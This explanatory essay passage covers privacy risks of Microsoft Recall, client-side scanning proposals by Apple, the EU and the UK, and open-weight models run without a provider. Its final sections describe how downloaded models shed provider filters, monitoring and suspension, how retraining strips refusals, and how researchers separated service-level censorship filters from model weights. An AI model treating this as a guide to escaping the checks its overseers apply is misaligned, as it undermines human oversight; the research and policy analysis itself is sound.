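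The next threat is someone who shares the home. A partner who has seen the PIN typed can open the Recall history without any technical skill. Peter Snyder, a privacy researcher at the browser company Brave, told The Register that an abusive partner could find visits to websites offering support, medical help or a way to escape. Clearing the browser's history doesn't remove the snapshots. A private browsing window keeps pages out of Recall, but the person in danger has to remember to use one every time.

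Microsoft has restricted employers more tightly. Recall is absent by default from company-managed computers. Administrators can make it available, but they can't start saving snapshots for an employee or view them. They can delete the snapshots by withdrawing permission for Recall. A manager could still tell an employee to open the snapshot history, and an employer can install other software to monitor its staff. Recall can also save snapshots of company documents that employees read on their own laptops, where the company's administrators can't control it.

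Police and border officers could search months of activity by typing a name into an unlocked laptop. If the laptop is locked, encryption protects the history only while its owner can refuse to sign in, and the law on refusal varies. In the UK, for example, defying a lawful demand for a password can be a crime. Recall also accepts a face or fingerprint, which may make it easier to physically force someone to sign in, because an officer can't take a PIN from a person's memory.

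A court order to Microsoft for the snapshots would produce nothing, but a court could order the owner to hand them over. In a divorce or a dispute with an employer, each side may have to disclose relevant records, and deleting them after the case has begun can be an offence or count against whoever deleted them. Before Recall, evidence of what someone read on a particular day would rarely have been available. The snapshots could also help their owner, for instance by showing what price a website displayed.

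### People who never agreed

Only the computer's user opts in to Recall, but it can also save what other people send them. If Ana sends Ben a message about her health and Ben has Recall on, his computer may save a searchable snapshot of it. Ana isn't notified, and deleting the message on her side doesn't delete his snapshot. Kaspersky's *Should you disable Microsoft Recall in 2025?* (2025) points out that Recall can also keep photos that a sender has set to disappear after one viewing.

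Ben could always have taken a screenshot, but he would have had to decide that this message was worth keeping. Recall keeps it without a decision, and Ben may not even know that he has it. In a group of 20 people who each have a 2% chance of running Recall, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33, or 33%.

The 2% is only an illustration, since Microsoft hasn't published how many people use Recall. Ana's message may also reach other apps and websites, because users in the European Economic Area can export their snapshots to them, either once or continuously.

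### How apps keep themselves out

In May 2025 the encrypted messaging app Signal started blocking Recall by default on Windows 11. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) explains that Signal marks its window with a flag normally used to stop people copying films, which makes every screenshot of the window blank, including those the user wants. The flag can also interfere with screen readers and magnifiers for people with poor sight, so Signal lets users turn the protection off after showing a warning. If Ben uses Signal with the default setting, Ana's message stays out of his Recall history, but she can't check whether he has kept that setting.

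Brave blocks Recall with fewer side effects. Recall skips private browsing windows, so Brave labels all its tabs as private for Windows (Sahib, *Brave blocks Microsoft Recall by default*). Ordinary screenshots and screen readers still work. Signal can't easily do the same, because Microsoft supports the "private" label only for programs that have registered to open web addresses.

Microsoft has built finer controls for companies, whose data-protection software can make Recall leave a single window out of a screenshot and keep the rest. Microsoft could therefore technically offer every app a direct way to exclude its window from Recall without blanking all screenshots. Signal asked for such a tool in 2025.

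Both blocks work only because Windows enforces them. Signal can encrypt a message from Ana's phone to Ben's laptop, but it then has to give Windows the readable text to display. If Microsoft changed what the flag does, Signal could complain, look for another flag or, as jlund warns, stop supporting Windows, which would hurt Signal's own users most.

### Microsoft's case and a smaller alternative

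Microsoft's main argument for Recall is that people often remember what something was about but not where they saw it. Recall can often find things that ordinary search can't, such as a chart from a video call or a web page that nobody bookmarked. Because its models run locally, it works without an internet connection and without sending its screenshots to anyone. Users can pause Recall, delete any part of its history or limit how long the history is kept. David Weston, a Microsoft security executive, told SecurityWeek that they can also remove Recall "completely".

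Recall's benefit may well outweigh its risk for someone who lives alone, keeps the PIN secret and works with hundreds of documents. Microsoft's argument that users make an informed choice is weaker. The user's consent doesn't protect Ana, and many new PCs encourage people to turn Recall on during setup, when few are likely to be thinking about a future divorce or a stolen PIN.

Microsoft seems undecided about what to do with Recall. In January 2026, Windows Central's *You won* reported that the company was rethinking it. By October, Microsoft was testing an app called Context Vault, which saves only what users add by hand, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*. The app keeps a much smaller record, with far less about other people, but it can't find anything the user didn't think to save, which is the problem Recall was supposed to solve. In November,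 *Windows 11* (2026), a report on the German site FinanzNachrichten, said that Microsoft apparently planned to roll Recall out more widely after some changes.

### The six powers over Recall

Microsoft chooses Recall's models, updates them through Windows and decides which computers can run them. It also writes the filter for sensitive information, although users and employers can exclude more apps and websites. Users can stop Recall by switching it off, employers by withdrawing permission on managed computers, and Microsoft through an update.

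Microsoft therefore has most of the control it would have over a hosted service, but it cannot read the record of what the user does. Anyone who can sign in as the user can read it, and so can malware that waits for the user to sign in.

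## Filters built into the device: Apple's 2021 plan, the EU proposal and the UK's planned law

The filter in Recall is supposed to keep a user's secrets out of a record on their own computer. Governments are interested in filters that would check people's pictures and messages for signs of child sexual abuse. Client-side scanning is software on a person's own device that examines content, before encryption or after decryption, for material that someone else has specified. Apple designed such a system in 2021 and then abandoned it. The European Union has argued about one since 2022, and in September 2026 the UK government promised a law to have nudity filters built into phones.

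Interest in scanning on the device comes mainly from end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message. Several large companies check photos on their servers, but a company can do this only if it can read the photos. With end-to-end encryption it can't, so the photos can be checked only on the sender's or recipient's device.

### Recognizing an image and acting on it

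People on both sides of this debate tend to confuse four designs, which come from two separate choices. The first is how the software recognizes an image. Matching compares a picture with a list of images that investigators have confirmed as abuse, so it finds only copies of those images. Classification uses a trained model to estimate what a picture shows, such as nudity. It can find new images, but a nudity classifier can't distinguish abuse from a photo of a toddler in the bath.

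The other choice is what the phone does after the software recognizes something. It can warn the user or block the picture without notifying anyone else, or it can report the user to a company or the police.

| | Warn or block on the device | Report to someone outside |
|---|---|---|
| Match known images | The user learns that a picture is on the list | A company or the police learn who has a known abuse image. Apple's 2021 plan worked this way |
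| Classify new images | The user learns that the software suspects a picture. Apple's nudity warnings work this way, and the UK's filters probably would too | A company or the police may receive private pictures that nobody outside has seen. The EU's 2022 proposal allowed this |

If a phone matches and blocks images locally, someone with a collection of abuse images could use it to find out which ones investigators know about. Apple's plan therefore made the match result unreadable on the phone itself.

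*EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a comment pointing out that Apple's nudity warnings are meant to protect children from pictures, while the EU's plan is meant to catch adults who share them.

### Apple's plan for iCloud Photos

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos as they uploaded them to iCloud Photos, its online photo library. Photos that stayed on the phone would be exempt. Apple's technical documents described four steps.

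The phone first used a neural network called NeuralHash to make a numerical fingerprint of each photo. Apple designed NeuralHash to give the same fingerprint after someone had resized a picture or altered its colours, whereas an ordinary digital fingerprint changes completely if one pixel changes.

It then compared the fingerprint with a list of known abuse images without learning the result. Child-protection organizations supplied the list, and Apple planned to use only fingerprints that at least two of them, under different governments, had submitted. Apple scrambled the list with a secret number *a* before putting it on phones. In slightly simplified form, a known image with fingerprint *w* appeared in the phone's table as *w*ᵃ, where all results are remainders after division by a large prime number. For a photo with fingerprint *y*, the phone chose a random number *r* and locked a small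 file, called a safety voucher, with the key (*w*ᵃ)ʳ. It sent Apple the locked voucher and *y*ʳ. Apple could then compute

(*y*ʳ)ᵃ = *y*ᵃʳ,

which equals the key only if *y* and *w* are the same.

With toy values of *w* = 3, *a* = 5, *r* = 3 and a prime of 23, the table entry is 13 and the key is 12. If the photo's fingerprint is also 3, the phone sends 4. Apple raises 4 to the fifth power and gets 12, which opens the voucher. If the fingerprint is 2, the phone sends 8 and Apple gets 16, so the voucher stays locked. The phone follows the same steps in both cases and can't detect whether the photo matched.

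One match wasn't enough to expose the photo, because each voucher had a second layer of encryption whose key the phone had split into pieces. Suppose that key is 5 and two matches are enough to reveal it. The phone picks a straight line that passes through 5 at *x* = 0, such as *y* = 5 + 3*x*, and puts one point on the line into each voucher. Apple can't work out the key from the point (1, 8) alone, because a line through it could lead to any key. A second point, (2, 11), determines the line and reveals the 5. For a threshold of 30, the phone would use a more complicated curve that takes 30 points to determine. Phones would also send dummy vouchers so that Apple couldn't count an account's matches before the account reached the threshold.

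Only then would human reviewers at Apple open the matching vouchers, each of which held a low-resolution copy of the photo. If the photos showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

The threshold of 30 matches was meant to keep accounts from being flagged by mistake. Apple reported three false matches in a test with 100 million harmless photos, but to be cautious it assumed a higher rate of one in a million. At that rate, someone with 100,000 photos would have an average of 0.1 false matches, far below the threshold. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

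### Why Apple dropped it

Security researchers, civil liberties groups and some Apple employees objected within days. Developers found an early version of NeuralHash in existing iPhone software and soon produced pairs of different pictures with the same fingerprint. Someone could in principle send another person 30 innocent-looking pictures that all matched the list. Apple replied that the version wasn't final and that its servers would run a second, secret fingerprint test before any reviewer saw a picture.

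Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had dropped it. It explained its reasons most fully in a 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group that wanted the plan revived. The reasons were largely those its critics had given two years earlier. Apple wrote that scanning everyone's private photos would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit. It added that searching for one type of content would make bulk surveillance possible and could create demand for searches of encrypted messages too.

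Apple kept the other part of its 2021 announcement, now called Communication Safety. When a child receives a picture or is about to send one, a classifier on the phone checks it for nudity. If it finds any, the phone blurs the picture and shows a warning. Apple doesn't receive the picture or a report. Apple originally planned to notify parents of younger children, but critics objected to this too, because a notification might endanger a child with an abusive parent. Apple removed the feature before release.

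### The case in "Bugs in our Pockets" and the replies

Two months after Apple's announcement, fourteen computer scientists, several of whom helped invent modern cryptography, published a general case against client-side scanning in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They argue that it creates serious security and privacy risks for everyone, while its help to law enforcement is "at best problematic".

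They worry mainly that such a system can search for things other than abuse images. The matching in Apple's plan works with any list of fingerprints. Someone could add a banned cartoon or a photo of a protest leaflet to the list without changing the code on the phone, and the phone's owner couldn't find out because the list is scrambled. Only policy would limit the system to abuse images, and a government can change that policy by passing a law. *Bugs in our Pockets* therefore compares scanning on the device to bulk interception spread across every phone.

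The system can also fail to catch offenders, who can alter pictures until the fingerprint changes, use another app or switch off iCloud Photos. Since the scanning software is on every phone, attackers can study it for as long as they like, to evade it or to frame someone. Abelson and colleagues reject the claim that scanning on the device is itself a security feature.

Apple responded that it would refuse any government's request to extend the list. No government could add an image alone, because each image had to come from two organizations in different jurisdictions. Apple's reviewers would also notice if the matches were leaflets. Every phone would carry the same list, so nobody could use it to target one person. Apple also pointed out that companies that scan photos on their servers can look at all of them, while under its plan it would have learned nothing about photos that didn't match.

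Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote in 2022 that they saw no reason client-side scanning couldn't be safe in many situations. In 2023, Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer designed cryptographic ways to prove that specific outside groups had approved a list and that a particular lawful picture wasn't on it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed, calls matching effective, already in use and protective of privacy, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

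These replies deal fairly well with a government that secretly tries to add an image to the list, but much less well with one that acts openly. If a parliament ordered Apple to search for terrorist propaganda, Apple could refuse only by breaking the law or leaving the country, and outside groups could approve the new list as easily as the old one. If Apple had no scanning system, it could also answer that it had nothing to extend. It made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to help unlock a killer's iPhone. Abelson and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument here, although how much it matters depends on how likely one thinks such an order is.

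### A million false alarms a day

Matching makes few mistakes when nobody is trying to fool it. Classifiers make many more, and the number of pictures people send makes even a small error rate a problem. Suppose people send a billion harmless images a day and a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them:

1,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000,000 false alarms a day.

Suppose people also send 10,000 abuse images that day and the classifier catches 9,000 of them. It then raises 1,009,000 alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred is correct. This happens even though the classifier correctly passes 99.9% of harmless pictures, because harmless pictures are so much more common. These numbers are only an illustration, but abuse images would have to make up a far larger share of what people send for most alarms to be correct.

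If the system reports to someone outside, each false alarm may show a stranger a private picture. Reviewers who spend 10 seconds on each alarm would need about 2,800 hours a day, or 350 people working eight-hour shifts. They will also sometimes be wrong. In 2022 The New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures after his phone backed them up. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

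The same error rate does much less harm when the filter only shows a warning on the device. Someone who sends and receives 10 pictures a day would see a mistaken warning about once every 100 days and dismiss it, and nobody else would know. A local block that the user can't override is worse, because the picture doesn't get through, but it still doesn't expose the picture or start an investigation.

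A threshold like Apple's would not stop a classifier with this error rate from wrongly flagging people with large photo libraries. A family with 40,000 photos would get about 40 false alarms, enough to pass a threshold of 30. At one error in a million, the expected number of false alarms for the same library would be 0.04.

### The EU's proposal for detection orders

The European Commission proposed its Regulation to Prevent and Combat Child Sexual Abuse, which critics call "Chat Control", in May 2022. In an essay on the proposal's history, Maria Entuc quotes Commission figures showing that reports of online abuse concerning the EU rose from 23,000 in 2010 to more than 725,000 in 2019. Part of that rise probably came from companies searching more thoroughly.

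Under the EU proposal, a court or an independent authority could send a detection order to a service with a significant risk of abuse. The service would then have had to search all its users' messages, including end-to-end encrypted ones. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) explains that this meant client-side scanning for encrypted messages. A new EU Centre would maintain the database of known material and supply the detection tools.

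The European Parliament answered in 2023 that detection orders should be a last resort, limited in time, approved by a judicial authority and never aimed at encrypted messages. Denmark tried to revive mandatory detection when it chaired the Council of the EU in 2025, but gave up after Germany and several other countries objected. On November 26, 2025, the Council agreed on a text without mandatory detection, according to *CSAM Regulation* (Pingen, 2025). Services would have to assess and reduce the risk of abuse, and they could choose to scan.

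According to *Chat Control is in the final stretch* (2026), by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, the Parliament now wants scanning to be mandatory but only where there is reasonable suspicion, as with a warrant. The Council wants scanning to be voluntary, which in practice lets companies scan everyone.

### The lapse and return of the interim rules

Since 2021, temporary rules had exempted voluntary scanning from the ePrivacy Directive, the law that Hanff accuses Google of breaking with Chrome's model. Companies do this scanning mostly on their servers, in messages that they can read.

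On March 26, 2026, the Parliament rejected another extension by 311 votes to 228, and the rules expired on April 3. Europol's director had warned that investigations would suffer, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. The centre-right EPP Group, the largest in the Parliament, said in *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting* that authorities were missing up to 55,000 reports a day. That figure seems to assume that scanning stopped, but by Entuc's account, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they were continuing to scan without the legal basis. If they did, the loss would have been much smaller.

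The Council sent a new version back to the Parliament in July. Rejecting it at that stage required a majority of all 720 members, not just those voting, and the opponents fell short even though they outnumbered the supporters in the vote. But the Parliament did add an exclusion for end-to-end encrypted messages. Regulation 2026/1881 now allows voluntary scanning until April 3, 2028. In a statement published by the Council of the EU (2026), France accepted it with regret, called the wording of the exclusion very broad, and insisted on a clear distinction between this text and the permanent law.

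### Where the EU talks stand in December 2026

The negotiators have still not agreed on the permanent law. According to a German diplomatic cable from November 18, at least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming (adults approaching children online to abuse them). The Parliament wants to limit searches to known material and specific users, with approval in advance.

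Negotiators had provisionally left encrypted messages out, so these seemed safe until late November. A document leaked on December 1 put this in doubt. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that Ireland, the current Council chair, has proposed removing explicit protection for end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association says this could permit client-side scanning. On the same day, nearly 600 security and privacy researchers urged the EU in an open letter to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. The member states' ambassadors met on December 2, and the final round of talks is due on December 8, though Reuter considers a deal by then far from certain.

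Removing the protection would not force Signal or WhatsApp to scan anything, but Entuc argues that "voluntary" may mean little in practice. Under the Council's 2025 text, a service that scans could get a better risk rating and money for detection technology, while one that refuses could face closer scrutiny and, if abuse material turned up, fines. Andy Yen, who runs the encrypted email company Proton, and the former member of the European Parliament Patrick Breyer call this "mandatory scanning through the back door". That may overstate it, since a large company can tolerate a bad rating. But the rating matters more if the encryption protection is removed, because a regulator can then ask why a service hasn't put a scanner in its app, and the service can no longer answer that the law excludes its messages.

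### Britain's ultimatum to Apple and Google

The UK has instead pursued filters that block pictures on the device. On June 8, 2026, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, gave Apple and Google three months to stop children sending nude images and threatened to change the law if they didn't (South China Morning Post, *UK’s Starmer gives Apple, Google 3 months*, 2026). The government also wanted the companies to stop children taking and viewing such images. It mentioned fines and, as a last resort, criminal liability for executives.

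Three months later the government, by then under Andy Burnham, decided the companies hadn't done enough, and culture secretary Lisa Nandy told Parliament on September 8 that it would legislate. According to The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images*, she acknowledged "significant commitments", including operating system changes and the age checks Apple had introduced earlier in the year. Apple said it had shared plans to strengthen Communication Safety, which now also works in some other companies' apps. Google said it was pleased with the progress and stressed privacy and access to information. But neither company's system blocks nude images across the whole device.

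*UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*, a UK government press release from the following day, gives three principles for the law. It must be impossible for anyone under 18 to take, view or send nude images, whether in the camera or in other companies' apps. The filter must be on by default. Only adults who prove their age through a robust check should be able to turn it off. Nandy gave no date for the bill and said the government would reconsider if the companies acted first. The government also hadn't decided which devices the law would cover.

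The case for the law rests on where abuse images now come from. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *On-device nudity detection has ‘powerful role to play’* (2026), 85% of the 311,610 reports its analysts confirmed in 2025 contained at least one "self-generated" picture or video. The charity dislikes the term because in many of these cases someone has groomed, tricked or blackmailed a child into using the camera while alone. Counted individually, 25% of images and 45% of videos were "self-generated", a total of 140,276 items. Of these, 18% were in the most serious category under British law.

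A filter in the camera could prevent such an image from ever existing. Matching works only after someone has found the image, and removing a picture from the internet comes after the harm. Reports of sexual extortion to the IWF's service for children who want a picture of themselves removed rose from 19 in 2022 to 394 in 2025. The filter could also work without reporting anything to a company or the police. This is a strong argument for it, and most of the objections in *Bugs in our Pockets* about secret lists and false reports don't apply to it. However, the IWF acts on material from all over the world, and a British law would reach only part of it unless Apple and Google chose to use the same filter everywhere.

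### What the filter would do to everyone else

The word "impossible" sets a standard that no classifier can meet. If a classifier's maker adjusts it to miss fewer nude pictures, it will flag more beach photos. A company that risks a fine for every nude picture it misses, but no penalty for blocking a harmless one, will make its classifier very strict. The companies have raised this problem with ministers, as well as the problem of pictures meant for a doctor. A 16-year-old who wants to show a clinic a rash might find that the camera won't take the photo, and under the three principles nobody could unlock it for her.

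The age rule also makes the law apply to far more than children's phones. Any phone's owner could be a child, so the filter has to start on every phone and stay on until an adult passes the check. Adults who have no suitable ID, or don't want to link one to a phone, would keep the child's settings. EDRi makes similar objections to age checks in the EU's regulation, warning that they shut out people without the right documents and that systems which estimate age from a face are less accurate for racialised people and those with facial differences. The campaign group Big Brother Watch describes the British plan as digital ID checks and surveillance software.

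Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, calls client-side scanning "the least evil approach" but adds that it creates an infrastructure for scanning message content. Turning a nudity filter into a reporting system would take a classifier trained to look for something else and a few lines of code that send the result to a server. Apple and Google could already deliver both in an ordinary update, so the filter adds little to what is technically possible. But it does add a legal precedent and a working system that covers every app, which a later government could extend for much less than the cost of building one.

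Outsiders can check a nudity filter more easily than a hidden list, though. Researchers can extract the classifier from the phone and test whether it flags pictures of protest banners, and they can record the phone's network traffic to see whether it reports anything. If the British bill banned reporting and let outsiders test each version, any later extension of the filter would at least have to happen in public.

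### The six powers over a filter

A local model run with llama.cpp on a laptop lets the laptop's owner work on private text without any company seeing it. On-device models can also be used against the owner. A classifier on a phone can check a picture that no server will receive, even in an app whose maker can't see the picture, so a vendor or a government can filter material it couldn't reach before.

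Under the British plan, the government decides what the filter must achieve. Apple and Google choose the models that do it and can replace them in any update. In a matching system, whoever maintains the list can also change what the filter detects. In the EU, that would be the new Centre.

Who sees the pictures depends on whether the filter reports what it finds. Communication Safety doesn't report, so it shows the pictures to nobody but the phone's user. Under the 2021 plan, Apple's reviewers would have seen low-resolution copies after about 30 matches. A classifier that reports what it flags might show a picture to reviewers or the police after a single mistake.

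Users lose almost all control over the filtering. A parent can switch off Communication Safety today, but the British principles let only adults who prove their age switch the filter off, and they don't mention letting a parent decide for a 17-year-old. Users could have stopped Apple's 2021 scanner by switching off iCloud Photos, but to avoid a filter in the camera, they would have to use a different camera.

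The last power, over the terms on which hardware and software will run, makes the British plan possible. Two companies control the software on nearly all phones in the UK, so the government can reach almost everyone by giving orders to both. This approach doesn't work for a computer whose owner can install a different operating system. If the law covers laptops, Parliament will have to decide whether people may still do that.

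## Open-weight models run with no provider

Anyone who can choose the software on a computer can run a language model that no company supervises. This gives a fraudster writing fake invoices the same privacy as someone working on a hospital letter. A downloaded model has no provider that can refuse a request, notice a pattern or close an account, and most safeguards and laws for AI rely on a provider to do these things.

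### Which safeguards survive a download

Companies that run chatbots don't rely on the model alone to refuse harmful requests. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), a paper on chatbots and elections, distinguishes "passive" moderation, which developers train into a model, from "active" moderation, which they add on top. In May 2024, for example, Microsoft's Copilot apparently gained a separate layer that blocked answers to questions about elections. According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), people who use ChatGPT on the web see an answer only if the model writes one and a separate moderation model doesn't flag the content.

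A provider can also guard against misuse by asking customers for a phone number or payment card, looking for patterns across months of requests, and suspending accounts. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hackers, some working for Russia and North Korea, had tried to use GPT-4 to research security flaws, deceive people and write code. OpenAI could detect this because the requests went through its servers.

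| Safeguard | Hosted model | Downloaded model on a private machine |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals learned in training | Apply to every request, though not reliably | Stay in the weights |
| Hidden instructions before each conversation | The provider writes them | The user writes them or leaves them out |
| Filters on prompts and answers | The provider runs them | None, unless the user installs one |
| Account checks | The provider sets them | There is no account |
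| Monitoring | The provider can compare requests over time | No company receives the requests |
| Suspension | The provider can do it the same day | Nobody can do it remotely |
| Withdrawal and repair | The provider can replace the model for everyone | Existing copies keep working, faults included |

Only the learned behavior travels with the file, and further training can remove it.

*Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes an informal test in May 2025 that prompted hosted models, and local models on a MacBook, for election disinformation and violent political material. The hosted models refused to write the disinformation, except for Mistral's Le Chat, which wrote it about American elections but not French ones. The local models generally wrote it. Most local models held back on violence, as the hosted ones did, but one that had been retrained not to refuse gave explicit instructions.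 A handful of prompts can't establish how common these responses are, and the hosted models were mostly larger, which could explain some of the difference. The results still suggest that, without a provider's additional safeguards, learned refusals protect against some requests much better than others.

### Censorship in Chinese chatbots

Political censorship is a clearer example of how some restraints are part of a service and others are part of the model's weights. Chinese law requires companies that offer AI services to "uphold the core socialist values" and to keep forbidden content out of answers. Training alone can't guarantee this because the wording of a model's answers varies each time, so the companies add filters.

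Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues looked for those filters in five chatbots in March 2025 (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026). They asked each chatbot 80 sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, five times in each language, for a total of 1,200 tests per chatbot. They also decrypted the traffic between the chatbot and their browser, so they could see text that the company had sent and the browser had then hidden.

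When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen who leads China, the model correctly answered that Xi Jinping does. After the answer reached the browser, a filter outside the model's weights replaced it with a warning about inappropriate content. The researchers found such filters acting when a user submitted a question, after the chatbot searched the web, and while the model wrote its answer. They note that the open-weight versions don't have these filters.

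The services varied widely in how much they blocked. Of the 240 versions of the questions, Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and ByteDance's Doubao only 14. The filters on questions nearly always gave the same result when the researchers repeated a test, but the filters on answers often did not. Across the five chatbots, the answer filters acted at least once in 349 cases, but in all five runs in only 29 of those, presumably because they react to words that the model uses in one answer but not the next.

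Developers who pay for direct access to a hosted model can encounter the same kind of filter. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes sending 646 sensitive topics to DeepSeek's R1 model through the company's own developer service. For some topics, the service returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

Other refusals came from the models. DeepSeek's chatbot gave the same apology 36 times, including when Ablove and colleagues asked about the Great Leap Forward, the 1958–1962 campaign that led to a famine. They didn't count these as blocks because the model had written the whole answer. On average, questions of this kind drew a refusal in only about three of five attempts. Qwen described the dismissal of the foreign minister Qin Gang as a normal rotation of officials in one answer but acknowledged it in the other four.

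### The same weights in two places

Researchers can separate the effects of the service from those of the weights by putting the same questions to copies of one model on two services. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared R1 on DeepSeek's own service with R1 on Amazon's cloud. They asked both copies and six other chatbots 100 questions on subjects that are sensitive in China.

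Nobody has an agreed list of correct answers to such questions, so the researchers measured how far each model's answers were from everyone else's. They turned each answer into a vector, as Recall does with screenshots, and calculated

deviation = average distance from the other seven models' answers, averaged over all questions.

If seven models' answers describe the events of 1989 in Tiananmen Square and the eighth model's answer is about something else, the eighth answer will be far from the rest. As a second check, another language model graded every answer for evasiveness, refusals and slanted framing.

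By both measures, R1 stood out clearly from the other models on DeepSeek's service but not on Amazon's cloud. On 100 questions about sensitive American politics, the two copies were almost indistinguishable and neither stood out, so the gap isn't just a general difference between the two services. Arbabi and Kerschbaum found the same pattern at an American company, Meta. On 50 questions about the company, the Meta AI chatbot deviated from the others, while the open-weight Llama 4 model it runs on didn't.

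*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) concludes that R1's political refusals persist when someone runs the model privately, whereas the preceding evidence suggests that nearly all the censorship is in the service. Its dataset contains about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and three other models accepted. In 97.3% of cases, R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and gave an official-sounding statement, for example that Taiwan has always been part of China. In the rest, it refused outright. One refusal in the paper matches, word for word, the apology that Ablove and colleagues recorded 36 times from DeepSeek's chatbot, which was running a different DeepSeek model. This match is good evidence that the sentence comes from training.

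Naseh and colleagues kept only prompts that R1 had censored, so the size of their collection doesn't show how often R1 censors. However, another AI model wrote 1,164 of the candidate questions, and about 1,033 of these are in the final set (10.3% of it). R1 must therefore have censored nearly nine in ten of them.

That is hard to reconcile with the Amazon result. The questions may explain part of the difference, because Naseh and colleagues drew their subjects from articles that Chinese censors had deleted, which probably made their test harsher. The hosting company's settings may matter too. Arbabi and Kerschbaum compared R1 mostly with Western models and didn't test a copy on a private machine. A researcher could settle the matter fairly cheaply by asking R1 the same questions on DeepSeek's service, on Amazon's cloud and on an offline computer.

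The evidence so far suggests that DeepSeek's hosted service and its R1 model both restrict answers. The service blocks certain subjects outright, sometimes after the model has answered, and the model itself tends to recite official positions and occasionally refuses to answer. Downloading the model avoids the service's blocking but leaves some of the model's own tendency in place. Independent groups have altered R1 so that it answers questions on these subjects with little loss on standard tests, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026).

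Running a downloaded model locally also removes the provider's filters against dangerous requests. The same download that lets a student ask about Tiananmen Square lets a criminal request malware without the filter that would have blocked the request.

### The case that local AI undermines oversight

Sokhansanj argues that AI regulation mostly rests on the unstated assumption that models run in the data centres of identifiable companies. A regulator can't see which model is running on a laptop, whether anyone has altered it or what it produces. The EU and China both require labels on AI-generated content, but other software on the same laptop can remove them. China can block a foreign chatbot at its network border, but a person can bring a model into the country with a single download or USB stick.

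Licences that forbid harmful uses are hard to enforce against people who run a model themselves. Courts may decide that nobody holds copyright in model weights, since no human wrote them. Companies also usually enforce their terms by cutting off customers who break them, which doesn't work on someone who already has a copy of the weights. To enforce any rule on private use, the authorities would have to monitor people's computers. Sokhansanj considers that impractical and a violation of individual rights, and looks for measures that don't require it.

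Three of the proposals are technical. Communities of developers, journalists and other professionals would maintain voluntary labels for AI-made content and enforce them through reputation. An "ethical runtime environment" would wrap a model in safety checks that its user could adjust or switch off, and would warn the user if someone had tampered with the model. A therapist might use it to block text that could harm a patient. Volunteers, helped by software, would monitor public programming projects to spot dangerous ones early.

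Sokhansanj wants many overlapping bodies instead of one regulator, an idea that the political economist Elinor Ostrom and others developed for climate policy. People affected by a system would take part in decisions about it. Canada already makes federal agencies assess the likely effects of an automated system before they use it, and Sokhansanj sees this as a model. Under the proposal, developers who follow good practice would also get some protection from lawsuits.

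These measures would mostly help people who already want to be careful. Anyone who downloads a model compressed by a stranger has good reason to check it for tampering. But a person who intends harm would leave the safety layer off and ignore the labels. Monitoring public projects doesn't require that person's cooperation, but it misses private ones. Sokhansanj calls the proposals a starting point, and the paper is more convincing about the problem than about the remedy.

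### Controls on a model in use

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines what governments could do while a model is running instead of when a company trains it. The paper rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring use, verifying which model is running and enforcing limits. For 15 of them, at least one major company already runs the basic technology. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, although a second rater scored seven and agreed exactly on five.

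The encouraging total applies to commercial providers. Ansari treats models on consumer hardware as a gap in coverage and does not rate them separately. Retraining removes controls built into the model, but controls on the surrounding platform can survive. The workable mechanisms for open-weight models are therefore those that the owner of a rented server can apply. None of the 20 mechanisms is adequate against a capable state that runs its own servers.

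One candidate is a customer check like the one banks use against money laundering. Ansari cites Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who proposed that cloud companies identify customers who rent computing power to develop advanced AI. These customers are few, and they rent many chips for a long time. People who only use a model send huge numbers of small requests, often through other software, so a cloud company would have far more to check. Inspecting each request would also intrude much more on privacy than asking who has rented ten thousand chips.

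### Evidence of harm and where the models ran

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer security agency, warned on November 24 of a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers have combined agent programs meant for testing a company's defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". One of these programs, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October. The agents work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little.

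The NCSC also gave some reassurance. It said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, their agents' activity was conspicuous enough for defenders to notice, and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

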